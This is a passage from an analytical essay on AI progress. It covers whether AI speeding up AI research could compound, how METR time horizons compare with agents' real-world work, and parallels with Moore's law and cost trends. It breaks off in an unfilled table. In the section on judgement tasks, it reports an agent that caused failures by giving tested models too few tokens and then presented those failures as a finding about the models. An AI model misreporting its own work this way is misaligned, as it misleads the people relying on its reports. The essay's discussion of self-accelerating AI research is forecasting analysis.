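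Cotra's guess of 10 for today depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose Anthropic has gained one more doubling of software efficiency than it would have at the old pace. If each doubling of research effort normally yields two doublings of efficiency, the company now needs about 41% more effort to keep up the same speed. With equal weights, that requires twice the labour speed-up, so the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 18. If each doubling of effort yields only one doubling of efficiency, the range becomes 16 to 36. The guess of 10 therefore holds only if returns to research are fairly good or Anthropic has gained less than one extra doubling so far.

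Progress could also have become easier for reasons unrelated to researchers' speed. Reinforcement learning gave large gains for little work when it was new, and if something similar happened at Anthropic, the labour speed-up is smaller in every version of the calculation. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but two numbers this rough could easily match by chance. Her argument supports a labour speed-up well above two more convincingly than it supports any particular figure.

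### When would the loop compound?

AI could double the speed of research once without speeding it up any further. The speed-up would keep growing by itself only if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner.

The simplest case is one where AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Software efficiency means how much capability developers get from the same chips. When it doubles, assume that the chips can do twice as much research. Now let *r* be the number of doublings of efficiency that come from each doubling of total research effort. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

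2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *r* is 1, doublings come at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (*r*) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |
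| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

In the first row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 14 months. In practice, some limit would stop the process, but efficiency could rise a long way first.

The condition becomes stricter if researchers also need to run experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed and *a* is one half, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 41%. Each doubling of effort must then yield more than two doublings of efficiency, instead of more than one. But better software can produce smarter AI researchers as well as more of them, so a doubling of efficiency might be worth several doublings of labour.

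Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into these same three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If a doubling of efficiency brings *b* doublings of labour, the loop compounds when

*b* × *a* × *r* > 1.

If *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, progress accelerates when *b* is 3, which makes the product 1.5, and slows when *b* is 1, which makes it 0.5. METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't show whether the product is above or below 1 for Anthropic, since AI can speed up research a lot even when the product is below 1.

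### The case that it compounds

Davidson thinks Anthropic's assessment makes an accelerating loop moderately more likely. The biggest change is in the first stage, where a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in research labour, which implies a high *b*. METR's pilot also supports this, since replacing one model with a newer one cut the human time for a task by almost half.

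For the second stage, Davidson argues that Anthropic could not have doubled its pace if a lack of experimental compute were already a hard limit. This counts against formulas like the one in which extra labour can at most double the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. If AI also becomes better at choosing experiments, researchers could learn the same things from fewer of them, which would help as much as having more compute.

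The third stage may also be stronger than Davidson thought. Some recent progress, such as the early gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than past research suggested it would. But attributing more of the speed-up to these easy gains leaves less to attribute to AI's own labour, so the same evidence can't fully support both a high *b* and a high *r*.

### What could damp it

Compute for experiments is the most serious obstacle. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic doubled its pace partly by adding compute, which weakens Davidson's argument about the second stage. Nobody would then have observed what happens when research labour rises tenfold but experiments don't. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute could still limit progress later, and that some algorithms show their value only in larger training runs. AI researchers restricted to the same chips might never discover those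 algorithms.

Diminishing returns to research would slow the loop even with plenty of compute. Chip makers, for example, have had to keep increasing their research effort to sustain Moore's law. The strength of these returns is measured by *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is not enough to calculate *r*, because the industry's research effort was growing too. If efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, or about 1.5 doublings, while research effort doubled once a year, *r* would be about 1.5. If effort doubled twice a year, *r* would be about 0.75, below the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress.

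Training also takes time. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists retraining models from scratch, costly experiments and diminishing returns as possible brakes, but concludes that none is decisive. If a new model takes three months to train, AI researchers have to wait three months to benefit from its improvements, however fast they work. Developers can shorten the wait by continuing to train existing models, as Anthropic and OpenAI probably already do, but they can't remove it.

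The remaining obstacle is research judgement. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose what to scale up. If those decisions took a tenth of a researcher's time and agents sped up everything else, research could become at most ten times as fast. Skill at choosing research problems is hard to test, because it can take a year or more to find out whether a choice was good. That delay also makes the skill harder to train with reinforcement learning.

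## Do gains on test tasks carry over to real work?

Gains on test tasks carry over to real work, but agents can do much less there than their time horizons suggest. It is less clear whether they also improve more slowly on real work. At OpenAI, the length of research tasks that agents can finish without help half the time has grown nearly as fast as METR's time horizons. The length they can finish 80% of the time seems to have grown much more slowly.

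### What the tests leave out

A test task comes with everything needed to do it, and a program checks whether the result is right. In most jobs, people also have to find out what is wanted, rely on colleagues, and make choices that no program can score. Agents may be unusually good at test tasks because reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer.

Kwa and colleagues at METR listed many of these differences themselves. Their tasks have no other agents to work with or compete against. Few limit the agent's resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. The researchers scored every task longer than a minute on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half,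 and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

The 30% figure dates from March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve most of METR's longest software tasks at least some of the time, so the low scores did not show a lasting limit. But a program can grade even METR's messiest tasks, so the tasks cover only part of what makes real work hard.

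### Are the human times too long?

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour to do work that was new to them. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On some issues from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than people new to the code.

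An employer would usually compare an agent with someone who already knows the project. If such people were always 5 to 18 times faster, the best public models' horizon of 27 hours would shrink to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon 8 to 15 months later than METR's chart implies.

A constant factor would not change the growth rate, but Witkin argues that the factor is probably not constant. Anyone needs some minimum time to do a very short task, while an expert might finish a long task far sooner than a newcomer. The longest tasks would then be shorter than they look, and the trend would be less steep.

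To estimate how much this could matter, suppose an expert's time on a task is proportional to *t*^*g*, where *t* is the newcomer's time. If horizons double every *d* months in newcomers' time, they double every *d*/*g* months in experts' time. If experts are 5 times faster on a five-minute task and 16 times faster on a 27-hour one, *g* is about 0.8, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.5. That is still faster than the seven months METR first reported. The error could also go the other way if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler suspects.

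Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite with a published list of their risks. Eleven of these families have solutions online, and another ten consist of public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise scores on only some tasks, and would exaggerate the trend if newer models had memorised more.

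Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's researchers has replied to the critics that the central findings hold. Witkin's evidence is good reason to distrust the hours on the chart's vertical axis, but it does not show that the growth is an illusion, so he goes too far in concluding that nobody can draw anything meaningful from the chart. Agents have also improved at private work inside companies, which memorised answers cannot explain.

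### When people judge the code

Code can pass its tests without being readable, documented or consistent with the rest of a project. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared codebase, care about all three.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time, roughly what its one-hour horizon would predict. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

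Every solution had at least three of five kinds of fault: wrong behaviour, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other weaknesses in the code. METR roughly estimated that even the four that passed the hidden tests would have needed about 26 minutes of repairs each. The average task had taken a developer 1.3 hours, so the repairs would have taken about a third as long as doing the work by hand. The tasks came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI, and the need for such repairs may help explain why.

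In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be.

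To make this allowance, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval therefore scored 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

This comparison is somewhat harsh on the agents, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Maintainers approved nearly the same share of changes from Claude Opus 4 as from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were less serious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code often failed the tests, while Opus 4's more often worked but was badly written.

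### What happens when staff delegate real tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing a company's everyday work. For its September report, it had an AI agent review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. The report left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the figures in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

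| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

Applying METR's formula to the October success rates gives a rough 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours, assuming each task's length is the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours). METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours, about 12 times as long.

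However, the two figures measure different things, because METR's agents work alone by design, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in whenever that seems quicker than waiting. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still be very useful, but it hasn't succeeded on its own.

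### Work that takes judgement

Epoch AI applied a stricter test by holding agents to the same standards as its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks from five categories of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

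The agents were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. A mistake like this would make a report misleading even if the rest of it were flawless.

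It is therefore hard to tell from a score of 65% how useful an agent is. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. If its average score rose from 65% to 90%, about 88% of its work would still miss at least one requirement and need correcting. If the score then rose to 96.6%, about half of its work would meet all 20.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees.

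METR's November update also included tasks that take judgement, such as designing new tests of AI capabilities and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers, who graded the AI-designed tests, considered none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. AI would need this kind of judgement to choose its own research directions.

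Agents can already do some open-ended work, though. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), teams of agents started with only a short description of a field and access to papers and computing tools. Within weeks, they produced research notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a proof-checking program verified several results.

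But they estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. So agents can be good at a task without speeding up the whole job as much, because someone still has to decide which output to trust.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this to remain true even if agents can do every task that people know how to specify. People would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster than before. On this view, a longer time horizon lets people hand over larger pieces of work, but people are still needed.

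### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do in practice. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons at 80% success, then compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on agents' work inside those companies. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* predicts horizons more than 110 times as long as the internal ones.

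The 26.7-hour estimate for the best models of 1 September is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Google's internal horizon works out to about nine minutes.

Critics object that the capabilities index may be a poor way to estimate horizons. Its estimate of 26.7 hours is about five times the 80% horizon that METR's own results imply, but even that shorter horizon of five to six hours is 25 to 30 times as long as 12 minutes.

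Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a file it doesn't have permission to change, or to find the cause of an error that left no trace. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but OpenAI's records contain whatever its staff asked for.

Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a share *u* of tasks is impossible, an agent must succeed at 0.8/(1 − *u*) of the rest to reach 80% overall. The table uses METR's formula with a slope *b* of 0.6, the value in the worked example for Claude Opus 4.5.

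| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon, relative to no impossible tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.45 |
| 15% | 94% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 100% | 0 |

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be a fifth as long, with no change in the agent's ability. Sessions that OpenAI's classifier wrongly marks as failures would have the same effect.

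Differences in the human times may explain another large part of the gap. METR timed newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time an experienced researcher would need. If experienced people are five times faster, the low end of the range for METR's engineers, and 15% of the tasks are impossible, the result would be a 25-fold gap. Nobody has published either figure for OpenAI, so this shows only that the gap could arise without agents being 25 times worse at real work.

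But researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. Agents would then do even worse on a random sample of a researcher's work than OpenAI's figures suggest.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's agents are far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam criticises.

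Naam's practical point still holds despite these objections. A manager who reads that agents have a 27-hour horizon should not expect to hand over three days of work and get it back finished. For someone who needs unsupervised results to be right four times out of five, 12 minutes is a better guide, at least for work like OpenAI's. But the comparison doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because they apply to well-specified tasks that agents can complete. The METR and Epoch AI studies in which people judged the work are better evidence of a real weakness, since everyone knew what the task was and people had shown that it could be done.

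### Does real-work ability grow more slowly?

An agent could be far worse at real work than at tests and still improve at the same rate on both. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier of METR's original tasks.

The maintainers' approval rate may be growing more slowly than the benchmark score. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. At one of the three projects, approval rose faster than the benchmark score. METR calls the evidence for slower growth weak, and it covers only five models.

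OpenAI's records are more recent and show rapid growth. In March, agents finished 23% of tasks that take people two to four hours. In October, they finished 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the length of task they could do at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

METR's formula gives a more exact estimate. When each month has its own curve, the 50% horizon grows from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. When the curves all have the same slope, it doubles about every three and a half months. The doubling time on METR's own tests is 3.6 months, so at 50% success, agents are improving on OpenAI's real tasks at a similar or slightly slower pace.

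At the higher reliability of 80%, however, Naam finds that OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The success rates on long tasks can't confirm this, because none is above 46%. Changing that 46% to 48% would cut the estimated doubling time of the 80% horizon from 19 months to 7.

On METR's tests, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, so slower growth at 80% on real work would be a difference between the tests and the work. Agents may have become better at long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Or a change in the tasks may explain the slower growth, since OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon would fall by more than half, cancelling out a doubling of ability.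 OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by giving its newest agents the same tasks that staff delegated in March.

Growth in judgement is the hardest to measure. METR's researchers rated the best models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago, according to Newsroom America, and now rate those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". This is clear progress, though the bar must be lower than the standard a design would have to meet to be useful to METR's staff. Two ratings on a scale with no units can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

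On the tasks OpenAI's staff do delegate, agents' horizon would have to double 6.2 times to grow from 2.2 hours to a working month of 167 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months from October 2026, a tentative extrapolation suggests that agents would finish half of month-long research tasks without help by about August 2028. If it doubled every five months, they would reach that point by about May 2029. The same calculation for METR's tests gives September 2027.

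## Is the agent trend the same kind of regularity as Moore's law?

The agent trend resembles Moore's law in shape, and developers have sustained it in a similar way, through rising budgets and a series of different improvements. But it is a weaker basis for forecasts because a time horizon depends on the test tasks, the record covers only seven years, and agent developers have neither the physical theory nor the shared plan that guided chipmakers.

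### What each trend counts

Anyone with a good enough microscope could count the 2,300 transistors in an Intel 4004, and the count would be the same today as in 1971. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the time horizons on METR's chart are statistical estimates rather than direct measurements of a physical quantity, so a better method or new tasks can move points that are already on the chart.

A chip with two million transistors has exactly twice as many as a chip with one million, but an agent with a two-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as an agent with a one-hour horizon. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes a seven-month doubling time to mean that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and extrapolates to systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. But the doubling time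 measures growth in how long humans take to do the tasks that agents can complete, and the same multiple can reflect a large or a small gain in ability.

The measure used for Moore's law has changed over time, though. Moore originally tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, while people now usually count the transistors on the largest chips. Transistors have changed too. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) notes that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early stand-alone one.

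Moore's law has held for more than five decades, during which the transistor count on leading chips doubled about 27 times. The longest time horizon for AI agents grew from 2 seconds to 27 hours in seven years, which is 15.6 doublings, although the two ends of that record come from different tasks. Moore had seen almost the same amount of growth, 16 doublings, when he correctly predicted a slowdown in 1975. The number of years also matters, because a trend that has lasted for decades has survived recessions and several changes of technology. The agent trend has been through only one large change of method, the arrival of reasoning models, and it sped up.

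### Why smaller transistors were better

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by the same factor, *κ*, and lower its voltage by *κ* too. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*.

*C* is the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage, and *f* is how often the transistor switches. Shrinking the transistor divides *C* by *κ* and *V*² by *κ*², and lets it switch *κ* times as often. Its power therefore falls by a factor of *κ*². But *κ*² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the power used per square millimetre stays the same.

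With *κ* at 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, and produced no more heat. This is called Dennard scaling. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that smaller transistors increased speed, used less power and made computation cheaper, so people came to expect computing speed to double every 18 months.

Nothing comparable explains the agent trend. A scaling law predicts pretraining loss from compute, but nobody has a formula that uses loss, reinforcement learning and longer runs to predict the length of tasks an agent can complete, measured in hours of human work.

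### The roadmap and the factories

Dennard's result showed that smaller transistors would be worth making, but not when companies could make them. A new generation of chips required new lenses, light sources, chemicals and testing equipment from many suppliers, all at about the same time. In the 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing a shared roadmap, which later became international. It listed the feature sizes chipmakers should reach up to 15 years ahead, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. A maker of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, could therefore start work long before customers needed the next model.

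Lu describes Moore's law as a coordination device for this reason, and notes that AI has no single accepted pace. The leading AI companies keep most of their training methods secret and have no common schedule for improving them. METR's chart records what these companies have achieved, but suppliers don't plan their products around it.

Each generation of chips also needed a more expensive factory. According to a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. By the early 2020s, it was around $20 billion. Transistors still became cheaper, because the number that fit on a given area of silicon quadrupled in the same four years. But fewer companies could afford the factories. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and only three do now.

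Agent developers' costs are rising much faster. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. A dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as the year before, which amounts to doubling every two years. On a logarithmic scale, this gain accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

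### How many researchers each doubling takes

Chipmakers also needed more and more researchers to keep doubling chip density at the same pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, the growth each one produces. They found that the number of researchers needed to maintain that pace rose more than 18-fold in a little over four decades from the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years.

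Chip research was still productive by one measure. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded about five doublings of the transistor count. The corresponding number for AI research, *r*, helps determine whether AI's contribution to its own improvement compounds. Estimates of *r* near 1 leave that question open, but a value of 5 would make compounding much more likely.

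The agent trend has relied on faster growth in inputs than Moore's law ever did. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year, a rate that produces 18-fold growth in about two years. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compute spending and researcher numbers are different inputs, but the comparison shows that the steady pace of agent progress has depended on rapidly increasing effort.

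### How Moore's law slowed

Dennard scaling ended around 2005, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At very low voltages, a transistor doesn't switch off completely, so current leaks through it even when it is idle. If the voltage stays the same while the transistor shrinks, capacitance still falls by *κ* and frequency still rises by *κ*, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so that area produces twice as much heat. Even if designers keep the frequency constant, heat per square millimetre rises by about 40% with each generation.

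In response, designers stopped raising clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion steps per second in 2004, and two decades later the fastest desktop processors ran at less than twice that rate.

Transistor counts kept growing, so chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. They put several processors, or cores, on one chip. They also developed specialised chips, such as graphics processors, which apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at the same time. These chips kept performance rising, but only for work that programmers could divide. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide, so AI gained far more from these chips than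 most software did.

Density itself then began to grow more slowly. In 2015 Intel said its new generations were arriving about every two and a half years instead of every two, and the next one arrived years late. Chipmakers partly made up for this by using more silicon. The 4004 covered 12 square millimetres, while the two pieces in NVIDIA's Rubin cover roughly 1,600 in total. About seven of the 27 doublings in transistor count since 1971 therefore came from larger area and about 20 from higher density, which means density doubled about every 2.7 years on average.

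Moore's law thus has no single end date. Clock speeds stalled first, density growth slowed about a decade later, and the number of transistors in the largest products is still rising. Lu adds that smaller transistors alone no longer provide enough improvement for AI.

Agent developers have similarly switched between sources of improvement. Reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's scores while its pretraining loss was nearly flat, and pretraining later began to improve faster. But a new source may not help with all the work that the old one did. Extra cores did little for programs that couldn't be split across them, and reinforcement learning helps most with tasks whose results a program can check. A trend on checkable tasks could therefore continue after progress on other work slows, just as transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds stopped.

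### The cost of a fixed task

Moore's law was originally about cost. In the data that Farmer and Lafond analysed, the price of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over 38 years, to roughly a hundred-millionth of its starting level. To see whether AI is becoming cheaper in the same way, one has to track the cost of doing the same task to the same standard.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025 on three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. It calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The number of tokens matters because a newer model can be cheaper per token and still cost more to run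 if it reasons at greater length. The estimates use models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software problems | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result is the most relevant to agents but by far the least certain, because its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no fall. The other two falls are much faster than the fall in transistor prices, which is about 1.6-fold a year.

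Prices could be falling only because competition has become tougher. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a roughly threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

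Epoch AI gives a similar overall figure, with costs falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, which uses the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. It warns that the fall may slow, because very small models may never be able to do general agent work, however well developers train them. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the saving.

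### The cost of the hardest task

A new desktop processor usually sold for about as much as the one it replaced, so buyers of the best chips got more transistors for the same money. Users of the best AI models, however, have had to pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The price of reaching a fixed score can still fall during that time. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

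Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast when cost was held constant. In mathematics and software, much less of the progress came with higher spending.

Agents' bills may also be rising because their tasks are longer. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore looks at cost per hour of human work. If an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10. People also charge more for longer jobs, so if horizons grow tenfold in a year, the cost of an agent's hardest task can grow tenfold without making the agent more expensive relative to a person.

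Ord used a 2025 METR chart that shows how long a horizon each model reached with different budgets. Extra spending lengthens the horizon a lot at first, then by less and less. At the most cost-effective point on each model's curve, hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher further along the curves, at about $120 an hour for GPT-5 at a two-hour horizon and about $350 an hour for o3 at an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, the horizons in METR's trend would grow faster than the horizons that are worth paying for.

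Ord acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model.

Ord's method also overstates hourly costs. It divides the budget in METR's chart by the agent's horizon, but that budget is the most the agent may spend on any one task. Raising the limit lengthens the horizon partly by letting the agent finish some expensive tasks that are much longer than the horizon, so dividing the limit by the horizon gives too high a rate. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

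Costs calculated from individual runs show no upward trend. For successive leading models, successful runs on tasks near the horizon have typically cost around 3% of what a person would charge. Even if runs that cost more than 1/32 of the human price count as failures, horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. These figures favour agents, which may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. If half of all runs fail and failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price, excluding the cost of checking the work. That is still far below a person's wage, so rising costs per hour probably did not drive the trend up to early 2026.

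METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures agents' cost-effectiveness in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric ...* reports underwhelming early results on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Research like this also requires paying for the compute used in experiments, and an agent's low hourly cost does not reduce that expense.

### How well do exponential trends predict?

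Many technologies improve exponentially, so researchers can test how reliable such trends are. Nagy and colleagues collected prices and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory. For each one, they used only the data up to some past year to forecast later prices, then compared the forecasts with the actual prices.

They tested several rules. Under a general version of Moore's law, the price falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind.

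The reason is that production usually grows exponentially too. If the price falls as e^(−*at*) and total production *x* grows as e^(*gt*), eliminating *t* shows that the price is proportional to

*x*^(−*a*/*g*),

which is Wright's law. The two rules then fit past data equally well. They differ only when production changes pace: if it starts growing faster, Wright's law implies that prices will fall faster, while Moore's implies no change. Nor does Wright's law help much when Moore's goes wrong. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

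The agent record has the same ambiguity. Training compute, spending and research staff all grew along with time horizons, so seven years of data can't show whether horizons depend on the passage of time or on those inputs. The known drivers of agent progress suggest that they depend on the inputs. Simply extending METR's line therefore means assuming that spending and the other inputs will keep growing as they have.

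Farmer and Lafond worked out how large forecast errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with a steady trend, so each year's surprise carries over into every later year. If the record contains *m* yearly changes and the forecast looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of the usual year-to-year variation, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

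The *τ* in the last brackets accounts for future surprises, and *τ*²/*m* accounts for uncertainty about the true trend. If two technologies are equally erratic, the typical error of a five-year forecast is about 46% larger with a record of 7 yearly changes than with a record of 37.

But technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. On average, the yearly variation was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both on a natural logarithmic scale. Time horizons that double every seven months improve by 1.19 a year on this scale, which implies a variation of about 0.92. The measured variation for transistor prices was 0.24. The table applies the method to time horizons and transistor prices, and gives the range that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

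| Years ahead | Transistor price (37 yearly changes) | Time horizon (7 yearly changes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
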